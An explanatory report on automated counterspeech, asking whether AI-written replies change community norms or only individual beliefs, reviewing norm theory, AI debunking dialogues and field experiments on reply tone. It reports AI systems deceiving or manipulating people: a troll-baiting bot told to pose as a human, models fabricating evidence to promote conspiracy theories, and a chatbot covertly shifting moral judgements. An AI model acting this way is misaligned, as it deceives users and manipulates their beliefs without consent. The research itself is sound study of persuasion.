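# Automated counterspeech: does it shift community norms or only individual beliefs?

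## What is automated counterspeech, and how does a norm differ from a belief?

Counterspeech is a reply that openly opposes a hateful or false post. The post stays up, and the same readers can see the reply beneath it. Defenders of counterspeech prefer it to deletion because it leaves people free to speak and can address the many posts that are nasty but legal. A correction is counterspeech that gives evidence that a factual claim is false or misleading. In automated counterspeech, software selects or writes the reply, using either fixed templates or a language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it.

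Researchers define counterspeech differently. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026), a survey of the technical literature, describes it as informed, non-aggressive replies. In *The Role of AI in Counterspeech*, Obermaier, Buerger and colleagues (2026) count any direct response meant to undermine hateful speech, including insults as well as factual rebuttals and appeals to empathy. The broader definition suits a question about effects, because researchers can't test whether politeness helps if counterspeech is polite by definition.

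Suppose a member of a town's online forum posts that the families in the refugee hostel on Station Road are thieves responsible for the recent break-ins. One person replies that these are neighbours and nobody should talk about them that way. Another posts police figures showing that break-ins fell in the year the hostel opened. Both replies are counterspeech, and the one with the figures is also a correction. The member who wrote the original post is the offender, the hostel families are the target, and the two people who replied are counterspeakers. Anyone else who sees the exchange is a bystander. As Obermaier and colleagues note, a reply may make the offender reconsider or become more aggressive, the target may or may not feel defended, and a bystander may join in or scroll past. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes of Norms*, argue that bystanders are probably the most important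 of these audiences because there are so many of them and their attitudes set the tone of the community.

Few people write counterspeech. Obermaier and colleagues cite a study in which only 25% of Germans who saw hate speech online stepped in. Writing a good reply takes time and some courage. In *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate*, Bonaldi, Chung and colleagues (2024) say language-technology researchers want to automate counterspeech because writing replies by hand is a burden.

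### How an automated system works

A human counterspeaker has to notice a post, decide to respond, write a reply and face the reaction. Software can take over any of these steps.

The simplest detection programs match a post's words against a list. Such a program would miss the Station Road post, which contains no slur, and would flag a sympathetic member who quotes a slur to reject it. Most current systems instead use a classifier, a model that has learned to sort hateful posts from harmless ones using thousands of examples labelled by human coders. Classifiers handle context better, but they pick up the coders' blind spots. Obermaier and colleagues cite findings that classifiers mark Black American speech as offensive more often than White American speech, and warn that accuracy drops in languages with less training data.

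The system then needs a rule for deciding whether to answer. It might reply only when the classifier is very confident, or only to accounts with a record of abuse. A generic reply is a prewritten message sent unchanged to many offenders, while a contextualised reply fits the particular post, conversation or person. Finally, the system posts the reply from an account whose name, picture and apparent identity the operator chooses. The operator also chooses whether to include a disclosure that the message or account is automated.

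A small working example appeared in October 2026. Tech Times UK's *WannaCry Hero Builds AI Bot to Trap Internet Trolls in Endless Arguments* (2026) describes a bot that Marcus Hutchins, the British security expert who helped stop the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack, built to argue with people who harass him. When a mean comment appears under one of his posts, Hutchins reads through the account's history himself and adds serial harassers to a watchlist. The program then catches replies from those accounts and feeds them to a language model, with instructions to pose as a calm, confident human and to be as annoying as possible while keeping the troll engaged. During a three-day test, one user spent about 20 minutes a day arguing with the bot, unaware that it was a machine.

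Hutchins wants to keep harassers busy so that they leave more vulnerable people alone. He measures success by whether the troll writes back, so the bot could succeed completely without changing anyone's opinions or the customs of the forum where it runs. Most counterspeech projects aim to do more than this, and it matters whether they aim to change opinions or customs.

### One belief and two kinds of norm

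Anna, another reader of the Station Road thread, looks in every day but hardly ever posts. She thinks it is wrong to blame the hostel families for burglaries. That is a personal belief, something she privately holds to be true or right, whatever others think. She has also read a dozen similar posts this year and concludes that the regulars usually talk like this. Her conclusion is a descriptive norm, a belief about what others in the community usually do. Because nobody objected to those posts, she assumes that most regulars find them acceptable. That is an injunctive norm, a belief about what others approve or disapprove of.

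The police figures might change what a reader believes about break-ins. Readers would learn nothing about break-ins from protests by ten regulars, but the protests could overturn Anna's view of what the regulars accept. A single reply might even shift her view of the two norms in opposite directions. If a bot complains that attacks on refugees have become common on the forum and are unacceptable, Anna may learn both that such posts are normal and that people disapprove of them.

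Norms can also cover how people argue. An epistemic norm is a shared expectation about how claims should be supported, checked and corrected. For example, members of the forum might expect anyone who blames a group for crime to cite figures.

### Why people follow norms

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has given the most exact account of how these expectations produce behaviour, in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006). Take a rule R, a type of situation S and a population P. On the forum, R might be "object when someone attacks a group". R is a social norm in P if a large enough part of P meets two conditions. These people know that R exists and applies in S, and they prefer to conform to R in S provided that they hold two expectations:

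- **Empirical expectation:** enough people in P conform to R in S.
- **Normative expectation:** enough people in P expect me to conform, and may be ready to reward or punish me.

Bicchieri then distinguishes between a norm existing and people following it. The population follows R only if enough of these conditional followers think both expectations are true. So a forum can have a norm of objecting to abuse, in the sense that many members would gladly act on it, while nobody objects because nobody expects others to join in. How much counts as "enough" varies from person to person, and theories of tipping points start from this variation.

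She uses game theory to argue for the word "conditional". Objecting to abuse takes time and may provoke attacks on the objector, but it benefits everyone who wants a decent forum. The standard model for this is the prisoner's dilemma. In her version, two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator 0. Players who care only about those payoffs will defect whatever the other does. A person who follows a norm of cooperation instead ranks mutual cooperation first, mutual defection second, defecting against a cooperator third, and cooperating alone last. That person's best move is always to match the other player. This turns the dilemma into a coordination problem, in which behaviour depends on what each player expects of the other.

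This also separates social norms from moral rules and habits. The test in Bicchieri's *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (2014) is whether "everyone else did it" works as an excuse. It works for someone who skipped their dues in a club where nobody pays, but not for a soldier who murdered prisoners. Habits aren't social norms either, since people brush their teeth whether or not they expect others to.

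The terms differ between disciplines. Bicchieri's empirical expectation is close to what psychologists call a descriptive norm, and her normative expectation is close to an injunctive norm. But she uses "descriptive norm" for patterns like fashions, which people follow because they want to do as others do.

Behaviour alone cannot show whether a norm exists. If attacks on the hostel families stop, members may have come to expect disapproval, or they may have lost interest in the subject, and only asking them what they expect would distinguish the two. Personal conviction is also a poor guide to behaviour. Bicchieri reports that many studies find no correlation between what people personally think is right and what they do, even for something as basic as honesty, whereas what people think their group considers right regularly correlates with behaviour. The correlation doesn't show which causes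 the other, since people may infer the group's opinion from their own habits. Still, it is a reason to doubt that winning arguments is the best way to improve a forum.

### When everyone misjudges everyone else

If behaviour depends on expectations, wrong expectations can keep an unpopular practice going. In pluralistic ignorance, most people privately reject what they think most others accept. Bicchieri gives the example of a community where many women may dislike wearing the veil and may not think that anyone ought to. Each sees the others veiled, takes this as a sign of religious conviction and infers that they expect her to wear it too. Bicchieri also cites a survey of landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s. All the landlords surveyed were willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be.

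On the forum, imagine that 80 of 100 regular readers dislike the attacks on the hostel families, but each of the 80 believes the rest do not mind. They all keep quiet, and each takes the others' silence as confirmation. Wang and colleagues describe this risk, noting that others can read bystanders' silence as tolerance of hate. In such a community, a few visible objections could make a large difference without persuading anyone that the attacks are wrong. This argument depends on most members actually disliking the attacks. If most enjoy them, an accurate picture of opinion would discourage the objectors.

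### The Rwandan radio experiment

The best-known evidence that norms can change while beliefs stay the same comes from a radio soap opera in Rwanda. In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009), Elizabeth Levy Paluck tested the effects of *Musekeweya* (*New Dawn*) ten years after the genocide. The soap opera follows two fictional communities whose quarrel over land and government favours ends in an attack, with obvious parallels to Hutus and Tutsis, whom the script could not name. The dialogue taught explicitly that violence builds up gradually, that passive bystanders share the blame and that trauma can heal. The programme also showed ordinary Rwandans making friends across the divide and speaking up against warmongering leaders, so listeners got both arguments and a picture of how people like them behave.

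Paluck chose twelve communities, matched them in pairs and randomly assigned one of each pair to *New Dawn* and the other to a soap opera about health and AIDS. Forty adults took part in each community, 480 in all. Every month for a year, research assistants played four 20-minute episodes to each group on a portable stereo. At the end, interviewers read out statements about beliefs and norms, and participants pointed to one of four circles to show how strongly they agreed.

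*New Dawn* listeners did not end up significantly closer than the control group to any of the seven beliefs it taught. The only significant difference was in the opposite direction, with listeners less likely to believe that traumatised people can recover. Their answers to the norm statements did change. They became more willing to say that people should voice disagreement, that people should talk about their trauma, and that trusting others is not naive. They also became less likely to tell their children to marry within their own group. Paluck estimates that a year of *New Dawn* would lower a person's chance of giving that advice from 50% to about 40%.

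Behavior changed too. At the farewell party, each community received a stereo and a set of cassettes to share, and two researchers quietly wrote down the discussion. In the health groups, somebody typically proposed giving the stereo to the local authority and the rest agreed, while the *New Dawn* groups argued about it. Across the six pairs, Paluck counted seven dissenting proposals in the *New Dawn* communities and one in the others. The counts were the same for remarks about the group's ability to cooperate.

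How well this supports the distinction between norms and beliefs depends on how the statements were worded. Several of the "norm" items were about what the listener thought people should do, or what advice the listener gave at home. In Bicchieri's terms, those answers are partly personal beliefs. Answers to the one item clearly about the neighbours, whether there was mistrust in the community, did not change. The experiment is strong evidence that public behaviour can change when the beliefs a programme teaches do not, but weaker evidence that listeners revised their view of one another. Paluck also could not tell whether new norms had changed behaviour or the reverse, and suspected both. And listening to a drama with other people for a year is far more exposure than reading a two-line reply under a post.

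Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) asked about other people more directly in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*. They had Americans estimate what share of active Reddit accounts had posted a severely toxic comment at least once in 18 months. The average guess was 38% in the first study and 45% in the second, but the true figure was about 3%. Participants could recognise toxic comments well, and they guessed fairly accurately how much of the site's content came from the accounts that posted them (38%, against a true 33%), but they didn't realise how few accounts those were. The size of the error depends on how toxicity is defined. Under the loosest threshold the researchers tried, 33% of accounts qualify, though people's guesses were still too high.

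In a third study, Lee and colleagues gave the real figures to half of the 611 participants. Those participants became better at judging that other Americans also want less harmful content online. Their cynicism and general trust in human nature did not change, so here again a perception of others shifted without a change in deeper belief. Nobody measured whether the participants then behaved differently.

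### What studies measure

Counterspeech experiments rarely measure all of these things. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (2023), a review of the field, finds the success of different efforts hard to compare because their aims and evaluation methods vary so much. Many studies measure only the offender's behavior. For example, Donnay (2021), in *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, counted the hateful posts that Twitter users deleted and the new ones they wrote over the following four weeks. The Dangerous Speech Project's *Research Review* points out that civil counterspeech can draw civil replies without changing anyone's mind, so a friendlier thread does not establish what its readers believe.

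Averages for a whole community can mislead in two further ways. A composition effect is a change in average behaviour caused by people joining or leaving. If a bot drives the three least civil members off the forum, the forum becomes more civil even though the remaining members behave as before. Homogenisation is a fall in the variety of people's wording, opinions or reasoning, which can happen while the average stays the same.

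| Outcome | What it can show about norms | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Offender deletes the post | The offender found some reason to withdraw it, perhaps a new expectation of disapproval | Whether the reason was disapproval, fear of a ban or a change of mind; anything about other members |
| Offender's later posts | Whether the offender's restraint outlasts one thread | Why it lasts; whether the offender has moved to another account or site |
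| Attitude survey | How many people privately support a rule | What they think others do or approve of; whether they would act on their own view |
| Guesses about what others do or approve of | Descriptive and injunctive norms directly; pluralistic ignorance, when researchers also survey private attitudes | Whether anyone acts on those guesses |
| Behaviour of members who received no reply | Whether a change spreads beyond the people the bot answered | Whether expectations caused it, since a composition effect or outside events can look the same |

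## How far can a conversation with an AI change one person's beliefs?

The best evidence that software can change a personal belief comes from experiments in which people talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they believe. Psychologists had often treated such theories as the classic case of beliefs that resist evidence, because holding them seems to satisfy a need for certainty, control or belonging. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that earlier corrections had been too general. Someone convinced that the US government carried out the 9/11 attacks usually has particular evidence in mind, and a standard leaflet may address none of it. A language model can answer the exact points a person raises about almost any theory.

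### The original experiment

Each participant first described a conspiracy theory they found credible, and then the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo condensed this into one sentence. The participant rated that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and the researchers kept only people who rated it 50 or above.

In the first study, 60% of participants were then randomly assigned to discuss their theory with the model, which was given their reasons and rating and told to argue persuasively against the theory. The other 40% talked to the model about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether they preferred cats or dogs. This control group was necessary because people who start near the top of a scale tend to answer closer to the middle the second time, whatever happens in between. All participants knew they were talking to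 an AI. After three rounds of messages, which took 8.4 minutes on average, they rated the same sentence again.

Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. A second study found a difference of 12.3 points. In both, treated participants lost about a fifth of their initial confidence. In the first study, 27% of treated participants fell below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of controls, so most treated participants still thought their theory was at least as likely to be true as false. People who called the theory extremely important to their worldview moved by only about 6 points.

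The researchers contacted the first study's participants again after 10 days and after two months, and found no significant return towards the old belief. Belief in 15 other well-known conspiracy theories also fell slightly, by about 3 points, although the conversations hadn't covered them. A professional fact-checker checked 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

These effects are large for this field. They are 1.15 and 0.79 standard deviations, whereas the authors cite an average of 0.16 from a meta-analysis of earlier attempts to counter conspiracy theories. The comparison somewhat overstates the dialogues' advantage. Restricting a study to believers limits starting scores to the top half of the scale, reducing their spread, so the same shift in points equals more standard deviations.

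In 2026 *Science*, which had published the study, issued an expression of concern about it. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* says that the team had applied its screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The team reported that corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. In September 2026 it updated its archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the reduction in belief is still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The original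 team has also found the effect repeatedly in later experiments, so the evidence for it no longer depends on the 2024 dataset alone.

### Antisemitic conspiracy theories

Unlike the belief that the moon landing was staged, theories about Jewish control of governments or the media attack a group of people, so they are much more like the posts that counterspeech usually answers. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, a report published by the Anti-Defamation League, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested conversations with an AI on 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one such theory. The conversations took place in January 2025 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

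This experiment had two comparison groups. One discussed working from home with the model, and the other read a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, with no argument. The full dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points compared with the first group and 9.3 points compared with the second, so the statement alone lowered belief by about 4 points compared with the first group. This is relevant to counterspeech because many generic replies do little more than tell the offender that a post is antisemitic or hateful.

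Across the whole sample, the dialogue made no significant difference to how favourably participants rated Jews. But among the 266 people who began with an unfavourable view, ratings rose by 7.3 points more than in the working-from-home group. So correcting a false claim about a group can soften some people's hostility to it, at least for a while. The dialogue changed beliefs less among the most hostile participants and the most committed believers.

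A month later the results were weaker than in the 2024 study. Rabb and colleagues estimate that about half the immediate change in belief was still detectable. Most of the loss came from the control group, whose average belief drifted downwards over the month and narrowed the gap. Treated participants' average belief, which had fallen from 82 to 67, rose only to 70. For attitudes towards Jews, they also estimate that about half the change remained, but a simpler comparison of the groups found no significant effect after a month among those who had started out hostile. That subgroup was too small for the experiment to settle whether the improvement lasts.

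### Facts, rapport and tailoring

Many features of a long, polite, personalised conversation might persuade someone. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed these features one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 participants. The first experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4 and the second used its later model, GPT-5.2.

| Version of the conversation | Experiment | Average fall in belief (points) |
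|---|---|---|
| Standard dialogue | 1 | 10.9 |
| Model informs instead of persuading | 1 | 11.6 |
| Model writes about half as much | 1 | 13.8 |
| Researchers present the exchange as a debate | 1 | 11.9 |
| Researchers warn that the AI will try to change the participant's mind | 1 | 9.1 |
| Model persuades without evidence or reasoning | 1 | 3.8 |
| Standard dialogue | 2 | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, no dialogue | 2 | 11.8 |
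| Dialogue about an unrelated topic | 2 | 1.4 |

Only the ban on evidence clearly weakened the effect. Under the ban, the model still told participants that their theory was false, but it used stories, analogies and emotional appeals instead. In 91% of these conversations, it opened by asking participants to think about people affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

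Rapport seems to matter much less than evidence. When Costello and colleagues told the model merely to inform, it dropped most of its friendly remarks and persuaded people just as well. But the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half the effect of the standard dialogue, so friendliness could add a few points undetected. The ban on evidence also removed source citations and precise detail along with the facts, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also concerns belief in factual claims, and an appeal to empathy could fail to change such a belief but still change what somebody posts, which is the outcome Donnay measured on Twitter.

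In contrast, *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) found that when a chatbot corrected wrong information it had given, people who felt closer to it changed their beliefs more. When an expert or a web page made the correction, closeness to the chatbot did not significantly predict belief change. The finding is a correlation, and the published statistics imply that only about 34 people were in the self-correction group. Still, it suggests that rapport may matter more when someone has an established relationship with the chatbot than after eight minutes with it in a survey.

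The identity of the source also explains little of the effect. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the dialogues still reduced these beliefs when participants thought they were talking to a human. In *Just the Facts*, people who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but the dialogue also worked well on those who distrusted AI.

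Personal tailoring is harder to judge. One argument for it is that people's reasons for a belief vary widely. Rabb and colleagues looked at what participants said in support of the "Great Replacement", the theory that elites are deliberately replacing white Christians, and found that 60% of the claims were each made by only one participant. A prewritten rebuttal would not address most of these.

The closest test of a prewritten alternative is *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026). Its two experiments involved people who held conspiracy theories about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, and each began within days of the event. Participants argued with a language model, read a fixed list of the known facts, or discussed something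 irrelevant. Compared with the irrelevant chat, arguing with the model lowered belief by about 7 points, while reading the list lowered it by only about 1 point.

Tailoring may not be the only explanation for that result, because the list also differed from the dialogue in other ways. It stated what was known about the event and didn't argue against anybody's theory. With few facts available about Trump's attacker, the model more often urged caution and asked what evidence would support the participant's suspicion. That may also be why the effect was about half its usual size.

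Two studies of American elections suggest limits to what tailoring adds. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of election fraud. Dialogues tailored to participants' values did no better or worse than dialogues tailored to their information, and both beat a simple statement that the claim was incorrect. In *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026), a large volume of balanced facts durably raised Republicans' confidence in elections, after earlier treatments that apparently gave less information had failed. No one has yet tested a full rebuttal written for one believer against an equally full rebuttal written for everyone who holds the theory. The comparison matters to anyone running a counterspeech bot, because a rebuttal written for everyone is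 far easier to check for errors.

### The same method can strengthen false beliefs

If people respond to what look like relevant facts, a model that invents facts should persuade them too. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 3,996 Americans who were unsure about their chosen theory. Their starting ratings were between 25 and 75, so the model could push them either way. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to make up evidence.

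A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards lowered belief in the theory by 12.1 points when it argued against it and raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for it. The standard version gave nearly the same results. Participants also rated the model's arguments as stronger and its manner as more collaborative when it promoted the theory. This fits with research by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, who found that people trust a more conversational chatbot more, even when its information is badly wrong (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

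When the model debunked the theory, 16% of participants moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it promoted the theory. The false beliefs were also easy to undo. Every misled participant had a second conversation, in which another model rebutted the false claims. In the first study, they ended up believing the theory less than when they arrived. This correction came within minutes and from the researchers themselves, conditions about as favorable as a correction can have.

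Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments cut its effect by about two-thirds when it promoted conspiracy theories, but left its effect almost unchanged when it debunked them. Part of the reduction came from the 15% of conversations in which the model never really tried to promote the theory and often ended up arguing against it. In the other conversations, it still raised belief a little by choosing true but misleading facts. Among four newer models, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

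An operator can use the same method to change people's moral views as well as their factual beliefs. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot that was secretly trying to shift their judgement of half the scenarios. Their judgements changed, and the change was at least as strong two weeks later. This doesn't show that their new views were better.

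### Why a public reply is a different situation

Suppose the member who blamed the hostel families for the Station Road break-ins joins a paid online survey. When prompted, he types what he believes and why, citing a neighbour's story, a photograph and a half-remembered news report. An AI model generates a long reply to those reasons, which he reads because the survey requires it. If the police figures surprise him, he can move a slider from 85 to 60 without anyone he knows seeing.

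A bot replying on a forum has only a user's post to work from. The user hasn't agreed to a discussion and can ignore the reply or block the account. A user who does answer may prefer to defend a claim they have started to doubt, because the forum's regulars would see them back down.

The most encouraging finding for public replies comes from *Just the Facts*, where a single message kept an estimated 79% of the full dialogue's effect. But the model wrote that message after the participant had explained the belief and the evidence for it in two separate answers. A bot could imitate this by reading an account's history, though old posts may not contain the person's reasons. Length is also an obstacle, because even the shortened dialogues contained nearly 600 words from the model, far more than most people would read in a public reply.

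Some people never reach the conversation. Participants in *Just the Facts* didn't know in advance that the study concerned conspiracy theories, which reduces the risk that only open-minded believers signed up. However, the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks and anyone on a phone. Rabb and colleagues call getting people to talk to the chatbot a central challenge, and the 2024 paper considers it unlikely that many entrenched believers would choose to. It does suggest that AI accounts could reply to conspiracy posts on social media, which could benefit both the poster and observers. None of these experiments tested such replies, and their private dialogues had no observers.

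In the debate condition, an openly adversarial exchange worked as well as a neutral one, which is slightly reassuring. But no one else was watching, so we can't tell whether it would work as well when losing an argument is embarrassing.

### What participants thought others believed, and what they said in public

No report of these conspiracy experiments mentions asking participants, after the conversation, what they thought other people believed or approved of, and none of the experiments recorded what participants later said in public. The experiments therefore show changes in personal belief but did not measure descriptive or injunctive norms.

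*Just the Facts* came closest to addressing the first question. Before the conversation, participants reported whether friends or family had ever told them that they agreed with the theory. The dialogue still lowered belief by about 7 points among the quarter of participants who reported the most agreement. It seems that people can privately give up a belief that those close to them share. But the researchers didn't repeat the question afterwards, and a conversation with an AI would give people little reason to change their minds about what their friends think. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a study of how flattering chatbots affect people's decisions, includes effects on beliefs about others, so researchers could add such a measure fairly easily.

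There is more evidence about public speech, though all of it concerns intentions. In the second 2024 study, treated participants became more willing to unfollow accounts that promoted their theory and to "ignore or argue against" people who believed it. Ignoring and arguing have very different implications for a community's norms, since only the member who argues voices disagreement.

In the last of their four studies on promoting conspiracy theories, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 1,272 participants to write an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after a conversation with an AI, and to rate how likely they would be to share it. After a debunking conversation, the share of participants who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would publish one opposing it rose by 22. Conversations promoting the theory had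 much smaller effects on posting, even with the models that raised belief most.

The gap between the two directions was just as wide among people whose private belief had not moved towards the model's position, so what people were willing to say in public did not depend only on what they had come to believe. Costello and colleagues suggest that participants became cautious because sharing falsehoods can damage a reputation. If so, the debunking may have worked partly through an injunctive norm, the expectation that others would disapprove. It may equally have made people unsure of their facts and reluctant to mislead anyone. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it included no question about other people's reactions.

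For ethical reasons, the researchers did not ask anyone to publish these posts. They cite evidence that sharing intentions are a useful guide to real sharing, but writing a sceptical post for a researcher is still easier than writing one for friends who believe the theory. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether opinion change from a chatbot carries over into later discussions with other people. On the Station Road forum, a dozen members could each come to doubt the burglary story after a private chat with an AI. If none of them mentioned it, Anna would still believe that the regulars accept such posts.

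## Does the tone of a reply change what the offender does next?

Field experiments on social media have roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses to the conspiracy dialogues. Researchers can track offenders' public behavior for weeks after a stranger replies to them, but they rarely learn what the offenders believe. In the main experiments, people wrote the replies and the researchers varied the tone.

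### Empathy, humour and a warning

In the winter of 2020–21, Donnay and a team led by Dominik Hangartner of ETH Zurich answered racist and xenophobic posts on Twitter (now X). They varied the message and kept the speaker constant, whereas earlier experimenters had mostly varied who appeared to be speaking. They searched English-language tweets for slurs and other abusive terms, then read the results to confirm that each tweet attacked immigrants or an ethnic or religious minority. Each author had a 20% chance of receiving each of three replies and a 40% chance of receiving none.

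The empathy reply told the offender that such language hurts the people it is about, for example African Americans. The warning told the offender that friends and family could see the tweet. The humorous reply was a picture of an animal getting in the way, with a caption asking the offender to stop tweeting. The team posted one of these replies publicly under the offending tweet within 24 hours. They used six accounts, which had about 100 followers each and did not reveal the owner's gender, ethnicity or nationality.

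Over the next four weeks the team tracked 1,350 users, of whom 259 were in the empathy group and 538 in the group that received no reply. The empathy message made offenders 8.4 percentage points more likely to delete the original tweet (0.2 standard deviations), or one extra deletion for every 12 replies. It also reduced new xenophobic tweets by 1.3 per user (0.1 standard deviations). Immigration Policy Lab's *Empathy Helps Counter Hate Speech*, a summary from Hangartner's institute, describes this as a drop of about one-third, which implies that users who received no reply wrote about four. The drop looks tiny in standard deviations but large as a percentage because a few people write many of these tweets, which pushes the standard deviation up to around 13.

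These results are weaker than they first appear. The team measured six outcomes for each message, which made it more likely that at least one would differ by chance. Researchers usually call a result significant if a difference that large would occur less than 5% of the time if the message had no effect. After a correction for the number of outcomes, the figure was 5.3% for deletions and 11% for new xenophobic tweets. A joint test across outcomes did favour empathy, at 1.7%. But the team had registered in advance the share of each user's tweets that were xenophobic, not the number, and that share did not change significantly.

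One reason is that the empathy group tweeted less about everything. They each wrote about 92 fewer tweets over the four weeks, and xenophobic tweets accounted for only 1.3 of that drop. It is hard to believe that one sentence from a stranger could have such a large effect, and the estimate is very imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost no drop to about 180 tweets. If the drop is real, the message may have made offenders tweet less without making their remaining tweets any less hostile.

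Humour and the warning had no significant effect on any outcome. Both are common in real campaigns, so this may be the most useful finding for people who run them. The team tested only one kind of joke, which told people to stop tweeting altogether, so other kinds might still work.

### Three appeals to perspective and a telling-off

A year later, some of the same researchers tried to separate several things that empathy can mean. In *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned the senders of 2,102 xenophobic tweets, most of them probably in the United States, to receive one of four messages or no reply.

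Three of the messages asked the offender to see the tweet from the target's side. In traditional perspective-taking, the reply asked the offender to imagine being, say, Asian American and reading the tweet. In analogical perspective-taking, it asked the offender to remember the last time someone attacked them on Twitter, and added that members of the group must feel the same way. In perspective-getting, the counterspeaker mentioned a friend or colleague from the group who is hurt every time they receive such tweets. This last message is the closest of the three to the earlier empathy message. On the Station Road forum, the replies would ask the offender to imagine living in the hostel, to remember being falsely accused of something, or to hear about a hostel resident the counterspeaker knows.

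The fourth message expressed disapproval. It acknowledged that the offender was angry, said they shouldn't use such language, and added that Twitter is nicer when people are respectful. It stated an injunctive norm without mentioning the target's feelings.

| Outcome over four weeks | No reply | Disapproval | Three perspective messages combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders who deleted the tweet | 5.1% | 6.6% | 8.7% |
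| Xenophobic share of the offender's later tweets | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Average likes for the original tweet | 1.98 | 1.50 | 0.91 |
| Average retweets of the original tweet | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The perspective messages clearly increased deletion, even after correction for multiple tests. The gain was 3.6 percentage points, or one extra deletion for every 28 replies, which is less than half the earlier gain. More than nine in ten offenders left the tweet up, whatever reply they received.

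The results for later tweets are less clear. The share of xenophobic tweets fell by half in both treated groups, but neither drop was statistically significant. Such tweets were so rare that a few prolific users could change the average a lot. This time there was only limited evidence that offenders tweeted less overall, so the drop of 92 tweets in the first experiment may have been due to chance.

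Empathy did better than disapproval in the table, but the experiment doesn't establish that it works better. Only the perspective messages differed significantly from no reply, but the gap between them and disapproval was too small to rule out chance. The analogical message did slightly better than the other two on deletion and likes, but that lead was also within the range of chance. An operator can conclude that a perspective message is better than no reply, but the experiment gives little basis for choosing which one.

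Other users also gave an average of 1.06 fewer likes to tweets that had received a perspective message. This is partly because Gennaro and colleagues counted deleted tweets as having no likes. If the deleted tweets were otherwise typical, the extra deletions would explain only about 0.07 likes of the drop, so most of it probably came from people who saw the exchange and decided against liking the tweet. However, the result for likes was not significant after correction, and the fall in retweets was not significant even before it.

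Two researchers classed the offenders' 418 answers: 13 were apologetic, 180 were attacks or repeated the original abuse, and 225 were neutral. With 1,470 offenders in the four treated groups, that is about 12 hostile answers for every 100 counterspeech messages. The same 100 messages led to between one and four extra deletions. No message drew noticeably more attacks than the others. Much of the case for automating these replies is that a person writing them by hand has to put up with this hostility for a small return.

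### Appreciation, scolding and the threat of suspension

Hemphill, Burton and colleagues (2026) ran a wider comparison on Reddit from November 2019 to April 2020, reported in *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots*. They wrote 35 short replies in seven styles, and a program posted one at random under comments that a classifier had flagged as personal insults. An appreciative reply thanked the offender for their willingness to argue and asked them to keep it friendly. A confronting one told people to stop fighting. Other replies apologised for the tense situation, suggested a compromise, soothed, urged people to leave the thread, or used a joke image.

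The paper concludes that such replies can reduce insults and that appreciation works best. But users who received no reply averaged 1.14 insults in the following week, while the averages for the seven reply styles ranged from 1.17 to 1.28. Users who received a reply were also no less likely to insult someone again.

The favourable result comes from a statistical model that takes account of each user's past behaviour. It predicts fewer insults after an appreciative reply only among people who already insulted others often. Judging by the published coefficients, the dividing line is where insults make up about 5% of a user's comments. Compared with no reply, an appreciative reply predicts roughly a fifth fewer insults from a user whose comments were 10% insults, but about a quarter more from a user at 1%. Thanking habitual abusers for their passion may disarm them, while a stranger's interference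 may irritate someone who lost their temper once. But only 269 people received an appreciative reply, and with seven styles of reply and several outcomes, some pattern of this kind could easily appear by chance.

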